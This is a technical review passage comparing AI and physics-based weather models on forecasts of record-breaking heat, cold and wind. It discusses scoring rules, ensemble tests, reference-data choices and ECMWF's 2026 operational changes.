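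The penalty for a false alarm can be much more than three times the penalty for a miss. If a model forecasts 41.5°C and the day reaches 38°C, the penalty for the false alarm is 0.25 + 3 = 3.25. If the model forecasts 38°C and the day reaches 41.5°C, the penalty for the miss is 0.25, which is 13 times smaller.

Under the threshold-weighted error, unlike the records-only error, a forecaster has no reason to depart from the conditional mean. This removes the dilemma but creates a different bias. Biegert and colleagues point out in their October paper that the score arguably favours AI models trained on squared error, because that training already steers their forecasts towards the mean.

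### The threshold-weighted potential CRPS

The third score corrects each model's systematic errors, then measures how well the corrected forecasts predict the tail. It extends a method from Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, 2025). They argue that comparisons with raw physics-based forecasts may also favour AI models, because weather services normally correct these forecasts statistically before publishing them.

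The calculation has four steps, carried out separately for each model, grid cell and lead time:

1. Subtract the old record for the month from every forecast and every observation.
2. Convert each forecast into a probability distribution, using the pairs of forecasts and observations from the test year. The only constraint is that a higher forecast must never give a lower chance of exceeding any given value. Among all sets of distributions that satisfy this, the method (isotonic distributional regression) picks the one with the best average score.
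3. Compare each distribution with what happened, counting only values beyond the old record.
4. Average the result over all forecasts, including those for days without a record.

The comparison in step 3 uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), restricted to the tail:

Tail score = ∫₀^∞ [*G*(*z*) − *I*(*z*)]² d*z*

*G*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most *z* above the old record. *I*(*z*) is 1 if the observed value was at most *z* above the old record and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better, and a perfect forecast scores zero.

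The table works through six days in one cell, ordered by forecast.

| Forecast minus old record (°C) | Observed minus old record (°C) | Chance of a record after recalibration | Tail score (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −5 | 0% | 0 |
| −5 | −4 | 0% | 0 |
| −4 | −2 | 0% | 0 |
| −3 | +1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| −2 | −1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| −1 | +2 | 100% | 0 |

A record followed the forecast of −3 but not the higher forecast of −2. These two days are in the wrong order, so the method gives both the same 50% chance. The average tail score is 0.5/6, or about 0.08°C.

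This model never forecast a record, so it missed both. Its score is still close to perfect because its highest forecast came on the hottest day. Adding 3°C to all its forecasts would not change the score, because their order would stay the same. The score measures how much information the forecasts contain, whether or not the raw values are right.

The tail score also avoids the forecaster's dilemma. When Lerch and colleagues applied it to distributions based on their three forecasts, the exaggerated forecast scored 0.575, far worse than the best possible forecast, which scored 0.018.

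Its main weakness is that step 2 fits the recalibration to observations from the same year that it then scores, which is why the name includes the word "potential". In a cell with a single record, the score is perfect whenever the record day had the highest forecast relative to the old record. Such cells are common. In the 2020 data for the June study, the 7% of cells that had any cold records averaged fewer than two each.

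### June 2026: GraphCast ahead of HRES

In June, Biegert and colleagues used the potential score to compare HRES with the same three AI models as the April study. They used 702 forecasts from 2020, with lead times of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days, on a global 1.5° grid of 29,040 points. They checked every model against ERA5 and took the old records from 1979–2019.

GraphCast scored better than HRES on monthly records at every lead time, for every type of record and every variable, including temperature, wind, air pressure and rainfall. FuXi was also generally ahead of HRES, and Pangu-Weather was competitive on wind and record low pressure. GraphCast's advantage on rainfall was largest at short lead times, although ERA5 is a poor guide to actual rainfall.

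The ranking changed little as the threshold rose from ordinary weather to all-time records. If the AI models' forecasts became uninformative for weather outside the range of their training data, the models should have dropped in the ranking at the highest thresholds.

The differences between models were small at individual locations. For values in the top 1%, FuXi had the best score in 28% of cases (combinations of grid cell, variable and lead time), GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%. But in 96.9% of cases, no single model was significantly better than all the others. These included 3.4% in which every AI model was significantly better than HRES.

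Biegert and colleagues also checked whether a forecaster could have used the recalibration in advance. They fitted it to 2018 and 2019 forecasts from HRES and Pangu-Weather, the only two models with enough data, and applied it to 2020. For the top and bottom 1% of values, the ranking largely held, with Pangu-Weather generally ahead. The check could not work for records because the recalibrated distributions contain only values from the earlier years, none of which exceeds the old record. Every new record therefore gets a probability of zero, and both models receive identical scores.

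The June result is therefore evidence that GraphCast's forecasts contained useful information about coming records, but it does not show that a weather service could have used them to issue reliable record warnings in 2020.

### October 2026: a different winner under each score

In October, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the April study's main finding depends on the choice of score by applying all three scores to the forecasts in their 2022 re-test.

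| Score | Treatment of false alarms | Result on records over land |
|---|---|---|
| Records-only error | ignores them | HRES generally best at all lead times, Pangu-Weather generally worst |
| Threshold-weighted error | penalises them more than misses | Aurora generally best, HRES worst at longer lead times |
| Potential score | counts them after recalibration | HRES best at short lead times, with Aurora and GraphCast ahead on cold at medium and long ones and Aurora best on heat at ten days |

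On wind, the models' potential scores drew closer together as the lead time increased.

The authors conclude that HRES's advantage on records "appears to be specific to" the records-only error. The potential score doesn't fully support this, because HRES was also best on it at short lead times. Exaggeration can't explain that result, since recalibration removes exaggeration, but using HRES-fc0 as the reference may still favour HRES.

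The threshold-weighted error reverses the ranking mainly because of HRES's false alarms. The table shows how much of each model's total error came from misses and from false alarms, with all lead times combined. The rest came from hits where the forecast value was wrong.

| Model | Heat: misses | Heat: false alarms | Cold: misses | Cold: false alarms | Wind: misses | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
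| HRES | 7% | 86% | 19% | 65% | 15% | 77% |
| GraphCast | 28% | 59% | 40% | 35% | 59% | 33% |
| Pangu-Weather | 60% | 31% | 82% | 9% | 68% | 28% |
| Aurora | 58% | 19% | 57% | 10% | 82% | 6% |

HRES missed 47% of heat records, but those misses account for only 7% of its total score. A model can do fairly well on this score by rarely forecasting records. Pangu-Weather correctly forecast few records of any kind, but it often scored better than HRES and GraphCast at longer lead times.

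### Miscalibration and discrimination

To find out why the threshold-weighted errors differ, Biegert and colleagues split each one into three parts:

Average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score from forecasting the average outcome every time. Discrimination is the improvement on that score from using the model's recalibrated forecasts instead. Miscalibration is how much worse the raw forecasts score than the recalibrated ones. For example, if forecasting the average scores 9, the recalibrated forecasts score 6 and the raw forecasts score 10, then discrimination is 3, miscalibration is 4, and 9 − 3 + 4 = 10. The raw forecasts score worse than forecasting the average, even though they contain useful information.

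All four models had similar discrimination, which fell with lead time and was consistently lowest for Pangu-Weather. They differed mainly in miscalibration. HRES's miscalibration rose sharply with lead time and became much larger than any AI model's. Aurora was generally the best calibrated.

A model is calibrated in this narrow sense if, when it forecasts a value above the record, the outcomes average that value. A single physical run would fail this test even if the physics and the starting information were perfect. The normal example shows why. When a random draw from the possible outcomes lies *d* above the long-term mean, the actual temperature averages only *R* × *d* above that mean, where *R* is the share of variance that the starting information explains.

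Suppose the record is 12°C above the mean and the draw is 15°C above the mean, so the draw forecasts a record by 3°C. With *R* = 0.95, the actual temperature averages 14.25°C above the mean, still 2.25°C above the record. With *R* = 0.70, it averages 10.5°C above the mean, 1.5°C short of the record. The miscalibration of HRES at long lead times is therefore largely to be expected from a single run, and a statistical correction can remove much of it.

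The split also casts doubt on part of the authors' explanation for the records-only result, which is that HRES does well because it forecasts records more often than the AI models. A random draw forecasts the right number of records but still has a larger error on them than the conditional mean. HRES forecast about the right number of cold and wind records in 2022, so frequency alone cannot explain its lead on those records. The potential score suggests that better information may be part of the reason at short lead times. Permanent offsets between HRES-fc0 and ERA5 may also contribute to the raw errors, but recalibrating each cell separately removes most of their effect.

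### Why June and October differ on the same score

Both studies used the potential score, but their comparisons differed in almost every other way. GraphCast beat HRES at all lead times in June, while HRES was best at short lead times in October.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, started from ERA5 | operational variants of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora |
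| Test year | 2020 | 2022 |
| Grid | 1.5° | 0.25° |
| Area | whole globe | land outside the Antarctic |
| Truth | ERA5 | HRES-fc0 |

In June, Biegert and colleagues repeated the comparison with HRES-fc0 as the truth and the operational variants of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, keeping the year, grid and area the same. GraphCast still generally beat HRES on monthly records, but Pangu-Weather fell behind except on wind and record low pressure. The choice of truth therefore does not explain the whole difference in results, although GraphCast had an advantage in this check because its extra training data included 2020.

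The October paper also reports a global version of its test, which adds the oceans and the Antarctic. In that version, Aurora and GraphCast generally had the best potential scores, and HRES led only on cold and wind at short lead times. The choice of area therefore explains some of the disagreement, particularly on heat. Aurora also beat HRES on the records-only error for heat at every lead time, so HRES's win on heat under that score depends on leaving out those regions.

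Neither paper isolates the effect of the grid or the year. The coarse grid probably helps the AI models, because averaging removes fine detail that HRES can represent at 9 km but an AI model on a 0.25° grid cannot. The October test year, 2022, is fairer to HRES because none of the AI models had trained on it.

### Choosing a score for a warning service

The records-only error shows how far off a forecast is likely to be when a record occurs, but it leaves out false alarms. A weather service that worries more about misses than false alarms may prefer it. However, a model that forecast a record every day could do well on this measure, and the public would soon ignore the warnings.

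The threshold-weighted error has the opposite problem, because it penalises false alarms more than misses. Biegert and colleagues caution against treating its three-to-one ratio as an economic cost, and say the score may not suit users for whom a miss is worse than a false alarm.

Taggart's method can also produce a score that suits such a service. Suppose protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. The service should act whenever the chance of a record exceeds 10%, so it needs a forecast of the value that the temperature has a 10% chance of exceeding. The matching score adds a penalty of 0.9 for each degree by which a missed record exceeded the old one, and 0.1 for each degree by which a false alarm's forecast exceeded it. The October study did not use this version, and none of its four models directly forecasts such a value. Ensemble forecasts do provide the probabilities needed,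 and Wessel and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues have both scored such forecasts on records.

The potential score is more useful to a service that corrects its forecasts before acting on them, for example by issuing warnings at a lower forecast temperature. But the score gives equal weight to users who fear misses and users who fear false alarms, so the model that scores best may not be the best for this service. The service would also have to learn its correction from earlier years, which the June study's method cannot do for records. The service could instead warn of less extreme temperatures, such as the top 1%, for which it would have enough past forecasts to learn from.

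## Ensemble forecasts and the choice of observations

HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each forecast a single value for a place and time. Weather services also run ensembles, which give a range of possible values. Two studies from October 2026 tested AI ensembles on record-breaking weather.

### From one forecast to a probability

An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members. ECMWF starts each member from a slightly different estimate of the current atmosphere. The less predictable the weather is, the more the members diverge.

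Suppose the old record is 41°C and 9 of 50 ensemble members forecast a higher temperature. The ensemble then gives an 18% chance of a record, even though its average may be only 38°C. A city that should act whenever the chance exceeds 10% would act on this forecast, but not if it saw only the average. Another city, with more expensive protection, might wait until the chance reaches 50%. Forecasting services issue probabilities so that each user can choose when to act.

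AI ensembles need their own source of variation. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, starts with random noise and refines it in steps into a plausible next state of the atmosphere, so new noise gives a new member. WeatherNext 2, also from Google, adds random changes inside the network and combines several separately trained networks. Google trained it on the full CRPS, the score behind the tail score in the previous section. For an ensemble, it can be written as:

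CRPS = average of |*X* − *y*| − ½ × average of |*X* − *X*′|

Here *y* is the outcome, and *X* and *X*′ are two members picked at random. The first term rewards members close to the outcome, and the second rewards spread.

In the earlier example, a day will reach either 36°C or 42°C with equal probability. If every member forecasts 39°C, the first term is 3, the second is 0 and the score is 3. If half the members forecast 36°C and half 42°C, the first term is still 3, but two random members differ by 3°C on average, so the score falls to 1.5. A lower score is better, so this training no longer pushes each forecast towards the middle.

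Using an ensemble doesn't guarantee that its members will go far enough beyond past extremes. Zhang and colleagues expected that AI ensembles would "likely face similar extrapolation challenges", because they learn from the same ERA5 data. Engelke, who co-wrote the study, told Tandon that models producing several possible futures are more likely to capture a record. These claims are compatible, since an ensemble may include some members that forecast a record, but too few. Dumé reported that by June 2026 the team was testing AI ensembles itself.

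Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and found that almost all tests on records used deterministic models, so there was little published evidence on how ensembles perform on them. One exception covered a single heatwave, in northern China in June 2023. An AI ensemble gave better probability forecasts of it than ECMWF's ensemble, although both ensembles' averages were too cool in the northeast. The review excluded preprints, including both October studies.

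### Heat records in 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. All the forecasts started at 00 UTC from ECMWF's real-time analyses and covered lead times from 12 hours to five days on the 0.25° grid. The main test checked the forecasts against HRES-fc0 and took the previous records from ERA5 for 1979–2017.

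Unlike the April study, they set a separate record for each hour of the day, so an unusually warm night can be a heat record even if afternoons have been hotter.

Wessel and colleagues also tested a statistically corrected version of ECMWF's ensemble, which is closer to what services publish. The correction replaces the members with a normal distribution:

Mean = *a* + *b* × (ensemble mean) + a seasonal term

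Variance = γ + δ × (ensemble variance)

The correction uses coefficients estimated for each grid cell and lead time from forecasts for 2018 and 2019. It can remove a local cold bias and widen an ensemble whose members are too close together.

They scored the forecast probabilities of a record with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the record occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 30%, a forecaster who gives 30% expects a score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 60% expects 0.30. The average includes days without a record, so the Brier score avoids the forecaster's dilemma, in which scoring only the days with records rewards exaggeration.

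Brier skill is the percentage by which a forecast's Brier score is lower than that of a reference forecast, here ECMWF's raw ensemble. The table gives the results for heat records. The Brier skill and occurrence ratios are for forecasts three days (72 hours) ahead, and the last two rows give the range across all lead times.

| Heat records in 2022, against HRES-fc0 | ECMWF, raw | ECMWF, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
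|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 51 | 56 | 64 |
| Brier skill | reference | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Occurrence ratio | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.97 |
| Records above every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| RMSE of the ensemble mean on records (°C) | 2.8–4.1 | 1.4–2.9 | 1.4–2.9 | 1.4–2.9 |

The occurrence ratio is the number of records that occurred divided by the number expected from the forecast probabilities. It is the inverse of the frequency bias used earlier, so a value above 1 means that too few records were forecast. ECMWF's raw ensemble gave records too little probability, and after correction it gave them too much. Both AI ensembles had ratios close to 1.

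The AI ensembles led at every lead time, though their Brier skill on the hottest 1% of temperatures fell from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days. A tail score that also counts how far a value exceeds the threshold gave similar results. The statistical tests are stronger than those in the April study because Wessel and colleagues resampled whole blocks of consecutive days, which keeps the grid cells of one heatwave together.

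The share of records that exceed every ensemble member is easier to misread. Across all days, the truth should exceed every member of a perfect 50-member ensemble about once in 51 cases. It will do so more often on days selected because they turned out to be records. An ensemble that exaggerates heat will also do well on this measure, which probably helped the corrected ensemble.

The July 2022 heatwave was one such miss. In London on 19 July, the HRES-fc0 temperature was higher than all 50 members of ECMWF's ensemble had forecast, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual value. In Brussels, the AI ensembles were too hot at first and then improved, while both versions of ECMWF's ensemble stayed too cool.

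The advantage varied by region. WeatherNext 2's Brier skill for records was 31–32% in Asia but only 9–12% in Australia and the southern middle and high latitudes, where WeatherGen's was 1–2%.

### Was the April comparison like for like?

Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing HRES with a deterministic AI model mixes differences in forecast type with differences in quality. Comparing two ensembles avoids this problem because both are the same type of forecast.

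As the earlier calculation showed, the difference in type explains why deterministic AI models underestimate extremes, but not why HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events.

Their own results suggest another reason. HRES was hotter than the mean of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, too often to be chance, and it was often among the hottest fifth of the members. Even in ordinary weather, the true temperature was above all of the ensemble's members far more often than below all of them.

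Part of HRES's advantage in the April study may reflect how closely it matches HRES-fc0. The raw ensemble used in the October study was also a weaker baseline than the best physics-based forecasts of the time.

The corrected ensemble is a better test, because the correction can remove local differences from HRES-fc0. The published figures imply that WeatherNext 2's Brier score on records was about 12% lower than the corrected ensemble's (0.76 ÷ 0.86 = 0.88), and WeatherGen's about 8% lower. These leads are smaller but still clear, though a weather service could probably narrow them further with a better correction, since this one used a simple normal distribution and was trained on older versions of ECMWF's system.

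Comparing HRES with one randomly chosen member of an AI ensemble would test the April result more directly, because each represents a single possible course of the weather. Neither October study reports this comparison.

### ERA5, HRES-fc0 and weather stations

The choice of reference data also affects ensembles. Using the same thresholds, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 record cases in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 in both. The shared cases were about half of the ERA5 records and 40% of the HRES-fc0 records. The overlap was larger for less extreme heat, with 65% of the ERA5 values in the hottest 10% also passing the threshold in HRES-fc0.

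Many of the unmatched records fell on similar days or in nearby cells, so the datasets often contained the same heatwave but disagreed about its details. They differed most over mountains and coasts, where HRES-fc0's finer grid matters most.

The ranking of the forecasts depended on which dataset was treated as the truth and on the time of day. It is night over nearly two-thirds of the land at 00 UTC and day over most of it at 12 UTC.

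| Truth | Three days ahead, 00 UTC | Three and a half days ahead, 12 UTC |
|---|---|---|
| HRES-fc0 | both AI ensembles ahead | both AI ensembles ahead |
| ERA5 | ECMWF's raw ensemble ahead | both AI ensembles ahead |
| Weather stations | WeatherNext 2 ahead by 10%, WeatherGen by 7% | WeatherNext 2 ahead by 19%, WeatherGen by 16% |

The table compares Brier scores on heat records. The choice of observations affected other measures less. Even with ERA5 as the observations, fewer records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles than exceeded every member of ECMWF's ensemble.

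The AI ensembles performed worse relative to ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5 instead of HRES-fc0, mostly because of records that exist only in HRES-fc0. They gave these records higher probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble did, which counts as success against HRES-fc0 but as false alarms against ERA5.

A version of GenCast trained on and started from ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in 2020. It clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when tested against ERA5 but did worst of all the models against HRES-fc0. An AI model learns the local biases in its training data, so testing it against the same dataset gives it credit for reproducing those biases as well as for predicting the weather.

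Station measurements provide a more independent test, because neither AI ensemble trained on them directly. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations, took the forecast from the nearest land cell within 30 km and defined records from each station's own history. Both AI ensembles again beat ECMWF's. For the AI ensembles, 50–52% of station records were above every member, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's.

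The comparison with station readings is the study's best evidence that the AI models' advantage on heat records is real. For forecasts three days ahead, that advantage is less than half as large as when the forecasts are scored against HRES-fc0, so some of the original advantage may come from matching that dataset. But station readings also include very local effects that a grid cell cannot represent, which add to every model's error and so reduce the percentage difference between models.

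The station data aren't fully independent of ERA5 and HRES-fc0, since ECMWF used them to produce both. The stations' coverage is also uneven, as Messori and colleagues point out. Some stations had data for as few as 20 of the 39 baseline years, so their records were easier to break.

Wessel and colleagues also adjusted the Brier scores for the disagreement between the two datasets. They estimated how often one dataset shows a record that the other lacks, and found that the AI ensembles did better whichever dataset they treated as the truth. This result adds little, because a score against HRES-fc0, adjusted to treat ERA5 as the truth, should be close to the ordinary score against ERA5, and ECMWF's ensemble did better on that ordinary score at the highest thresholds three days out. The mismatch may arise because they estimated those rates in ten broad bands of forecast probability, and most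 forecasts for such rare events fall in the lowest band.

### A second test, with cold and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind records over land in 2022, from two to ten days ahead. The ensembles were WeatherNext 2, GenCast-mini (a small version of GenCast), and the research models ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. The researchers used a 1.5° grid and took the old records from ERA5 for 1979–2021.

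The longer baseline makes this a stricter test of new extremes for WeatherNext 2, because the version used for these forecasts was trained on data through 2021. Wessel and colleagues' baseline ended in 2017, so if they used the same version, its training data may already have included values as extreme as some of their 2022 records. In an unchanging climate, this would be true of about one record in 11, and warming would raise the share.

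The tail score from the previous section was applied to each ensemble's own probabilities, without recalibration. The table shows how much the AI ensembles reduced this score relative to ECMWF's raw ensemble, with ERA5 as the truth.

| Records in 2022, against ERA5 | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, all four AI ensembles | 18–34% | 2–10% |
| Cold, all four AI ensembles | 34–41% | 9–17% |
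| Wind, all except GenCast-mini | 16–19% | still ahead |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | 29% worse | still worse |

In this test, WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat at every lead time when scored against ERA5, unlike in the study by Wessel and colleagues. The coarser grid probably explains much of the difference, because averaging removes most of the mountain detail on which ERA5 and HRES-fc0 disagree. The test also used one threshold for the whole day, so it included few warm nights.

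With HRES-fc0 as the truth, the three ensembles that started from ERA5 generally did worse than ECMWF's ensemble at the heat-record threshold. On wind, WeatherNext 2 stayed ahead of ECMWF's ensemble, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast were about level with it, and GenCast-mini was behind. WeatherNext 2 had an advantage in this check because Google had trained it further on HRES-fc0 and started its forecasts from the same data.

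A model can improve its tail score without forecasting the records that occur any better. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain over ECMWF's ensemble on heat records two days ahead came from giving lower probabilities to records that didn't happen. When records did occur, the two had almost the same tail score. For the other three models, 42% to 46% of the gain came from observed records. A service that mainly wants to avoid missing records would therefore gain less from WeatherNext 2 than its overall score suggests, at least when forecasts are verified against ERA5.

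Van Velthoven and colleagues also raised the threshold beyond the old record, in steps scaled to how much each cell's monthly extremes vary from year to year. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the AI ensembles' advantage in forecasting heat two days ahead grew to 55–62%. But only 28 cases passed that threshold, and some probably belonged to the same heatwaves. ECMWF's ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and these false alarms account for much of the AI ensembles' growing advantage.

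The evidence for cold is stronger. At the same distance beyond the record, 203 cases occurred, and all four AI ensembles scored better on them than ECMWF's ensemble did. WeatherNext 2's average tail score was 0.38°C, compared with 0.74°C for ECMWF's ensemble. This would be hard to explain if AI models were generally unable to forecast beyond local records.

The main ensemble comparisons in both October studies cover only 2022, so they include the same heatwaves and neither can confirm that the other's results hold in other years. Wessel and colleagues tested only heat, and neither study tested rainfall. Neither study ran GraphCast, Pangu-Weather or FuXi as an ensemble, so the only direct evidence on those three models in either study comes from Van Velthoven and colleagues' separate test of the models' single forecasts for 2020. The ensemble results show that newer AI systems, built to forecast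 a range of outcomes, can beat the physics-based ensemble of 2022 on heat records.

### What ECMWF runs in late 2026

ECMWF no longer issues a separate forecast called HRES, but the control member of its ensemble is the same type of forecast. The control starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere, without the changes added to the other members. According to slides from ECMWF (2025), the November 2024 upgrade made HRES and the control identical, with a 9 km grid, 137 levels and a 15-day range for the runs that start at 00 and 12 UTC.

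On 12 May 2026, ECMWF removed the duplicate as part of an upgrade called Cycle 50r1. It kept the data stream that had been HRES and renamed it "ENS control" (ECMWF, 2026, *Description of the upgrade*). ECMWF has also made its ensemble's grid finer since 2022, so the October results may overstate the AI advantage over the current system.

ECMWF runs its own AI system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. AIFS produces both a single forecast and an ensemble. It became operational in February 2025, and version 2 went live with Cycle 50r1. Neither October study tested the AIFS ensemble, so they don't show how well it forecasts record-breaking weather.

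AIFS still depends on the physics-based system. Its ensemble runs on a grid of about 31 km and starts from the physics-based analysis, according to ECMWF documentation. Switching off the physics-based system would therefore also remove the starting point for the AI forecasts. AIFS was also trained on ERA5, which ECMWF produced with an older version of the same physics-based model.

The May upgrade also ended ECMWF's real-time runs of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and Nvidia's FourCastNet. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) describes a two-month trial before the upgrade, in which AI models were started from the new analysis. The physics-based forecasts improved. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet changed little, while GraphCast, Aurora and the previous version of AIFS got worse.

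The models that got worse were those trained further on older operational analyses. Such training improves the forecasts but makes the model depend more on one version of the analysis. GraphCast's forecasts, for example, became colder over northeastern Europe and Russia, perhaps because the new analysis treats sea ice differently. ECMWF avoided the problem in AIFS version 2 by including trial data from the new analysis in its training.

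This limits how far the results for operational AI models in 2020 and 2022 apply today. An upgrade to the physics-based system can shift an unchanged AI model's forecasts and may change how often the AI model forecasts records.

Other weather services run their own AI models. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues list AICON in Germany, GEML in Canada, and AIGFS and the ensemble AIGEFS in the United States. They also note that the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet have replaced those models with probabilistic ones.

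ECMWF began producing ERA6, the successor to ERA5, in March 2026, according to slides from ECMWF (2026). ERA6 uses a much newer version of the forecasting system, so it should agree more closely with current analyses. Training models on ERA6 could reduce the mismatch that complicates all these comparisons.

### Recommendations to forecasting centres

Zhang and colleagues call it "vital to fund and run" physics-based and AI models in parallel. Fischer, a co-author, described the study to Tandon as a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. In the KIT (2026) press release, Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

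Two researchers outside the study broadly agreed. Martin Schultz of the University of Cologne told Tandon that the results justify keeping physics-based forecasts despite the enormous computing power they need. Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University advised against relying too heavily on the AI models in the study, but noted that they belong to an older generation.

The October studies, which came after these comments, weaken the case for treating physics-based forecasts as the better guide to record heat, but not the case for running both kinds of model. AI models still need the physics-based analysis to start from, their results on wind are mixed, and neither study tested record rainfall. When ECMWF launched AIFS, Florian Pappenberger, then its director of forecasts and services, called it and the physics-based system "complementary" in an ECMWF announcement.

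A centre can also combine machine-learning and physics-based models. Messori and colleagues found that these hybrids give some of the largest and most consistent improvements in forecasts of extremes. In one Canadian system, GraphCast steers the large-scale weather patterns in a physics-based model, which supplies the fine detail. Another approach uses machine learning to correct the output of a physics-based model, much as the statistical correction did for ECMWF's ensemble. Hybrids can also lose skill in extreme or unusual conditions, according to the review, and few studies have tested them on record-breaking weather.

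For future comparisons, Messori and colleagues recommend starting all models from the same analysis and checking them against data independent of every model, such as station measurements. They also recommend reporting results separately for records and for extremes within the range of past weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues had to generate three of their four AI ensembles themselves, because few archives of AI ensemble forecasts cover a year that none of the models had trained on. They ask developers to publish the forecasts of every ensemble member.

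## Tests of whether AI models can forecast what they have not seen

Zhang and colleagues attribute the AI models' larger errors on records to trouble extrapolating. If they are right, the models should do better on extremes that appear often in their training data and fail on weather deliberately removed from it. Researchers have tested both predictions.

### Milder extremes

AI models compare better with HRES on milder extremes. In Lam and colleagues' tests, GraphCast was better than HRES at identifying the hottest 2% of temperatures five and ten days ahead. Messori and colleagues report that it also did better on extreme cold at most lead times. They also cite a 2024 study by Ben Bouallègue and colleagues in which Pangu-Weather matched HRES on winter cold extremes in Europe. It did significantly better than HRES on summer temperatures between the 75th and 90th percentiles, which are warm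 but far from records.

*Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024), the closest counterpart to the April study, compared HRES with GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind. Biegert and colleagues describe the result as a marginal win for the AI models, while Messori and colleagues call the models comparable overall in their review.

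The AI models had smaller errors than HRES at short lead times but larger ones beyond five to seven days. On temperature extremes, they beat HRES in the tropics but did worse at higher latitudes and on the eastern sides of ocean basins. Their training may explain the effect of latitude, because the loss weights each grid cell by its area, so errors near the equator count most.

The same two researchers tested AIFS in 2025 and found similarly mixed results. AIFS beat HRES on temperature and wind extremes in many places, but HRES had smaller errors at many points on land, especially at longer lead times.

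### Rarity or method

The scoring method alone does not explain why HRES wins on records but not on the top 5%. Biegert and colleagues point out that Olivetti and Messori, like Zhang and colleagues, calculated errors only for extremes that occurred. Both studies' scoring therefore favors exaggerated forecasts, although more strongly for rarer events.

The studies differ in other ways that could affect their results. Zhang and colleagues tested only land, where HRES does relatively well, while Olivetti and Messori included the oceans. Olivetti and Messori also started every model from the same analysis, whereas the main comparison in the April study started the AI models from ERA5.

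The ranking of two forecasting systems can reverse for rare events even if nothing special happens at the edge of the training data. The table adds a milder day to the earlier comparison of two forecasts, one that averages the possible outcomes and one that gives a single outcome from a slightly better-informed system.

| Temperature on the day | RMSE of the average (°C) | RMSE of the single outcome (°C) |
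|---|---|---|
| 8°C above the mean, typical of the hottest 5% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 12°C above the mean, at the record | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 15°C above the mean, 3°C beyond the record | 1.15 | 1.07 |

The ranking changes at about 10.8°C above the mean, because the bias of the average grows faster as days become more extreme. If HRES has slightly better information than the AI models, it could do worse than them on the top 5% of days and better on records, even if the AI models have no trouble extrapolating.

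The lead times fit this explanation less well. On the top 5%, the AI models did best at short lead times, but on records HRES had its widest advantage at those same lead times. Averaging should matter little at short lead times, because few outcomes are still possible. Trouble with extrapolation could explain the difference between the top 5% and records, but so could the reference data used to score HRES.

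In Biegert and colleagues' June 2026 study, the models' ranking after recalibration was nearly the same for record-breaking weather as for ordinary weather, so the AI forecasts were not noticeably less informative relative to HRES when events were rare.

### Single heatwaves and storms

In *Validating deep learning weather forecast models on recent high-impact extreme events* (2025), Pasche and colleagues tested GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, which broke national records by several degrees. Three of the five authors also wrote the April study.

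According to the review by Messori and colleagues, the two AI models were about as accurate as HRES at individual locations but less accurate over the whole region and period. HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at short lead times, but not in ordinary summers. Pasche and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the AI models extrapolate poorly. However, the AI models forecast the sharp drop in temperature after the peak better than HRES did.

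*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public benchmark of events from 2020 to 2024 that includes the same heatwave. The benchmark checks temperatures against weather stations wherever there are enough of them. ECMWF's AIFS was the only AI model to beat HRES at all lead times on the heatwave's highest temperature. None of the AI models beat HRES on the overnight low, which matters because people cannot cool down on very hot nights.

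The benchmark also includes marginal events, to catch models that do well on extremes by forecasting them too often. All the AI models beat HRES on the marginal temperature events. The ranking on this heatwave resembles the April study's result on records. The station readings make it unlikely that a favourable reference dataset explains the ranking.

AIFS may have done well because it is a newer model, but its training data could also have helped. McGovern and colleagues chose 2020–2024 because many AI models had not trained on those years, but they acknowledge that some recent models train on all of ERA5. If AIFS's training data included June 2021, its forecast of the heatwave was not a test on unseen weather.

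Results on extreme cold are even less consistent. Pasche and colleagues found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather beat HRES at several lead times on the North American winter storm of February 2021. Huang and colleagues (2026), also included in the review, tested Aurora on the Texas freeze during the same storm. Aurora matched GFS, the main US physics-based model, one day ahead but did much worse than GFS seven days ahead. In the benchmark, all the models had difficulty predicting the lowest temperatures of major freezes at longer lead times.

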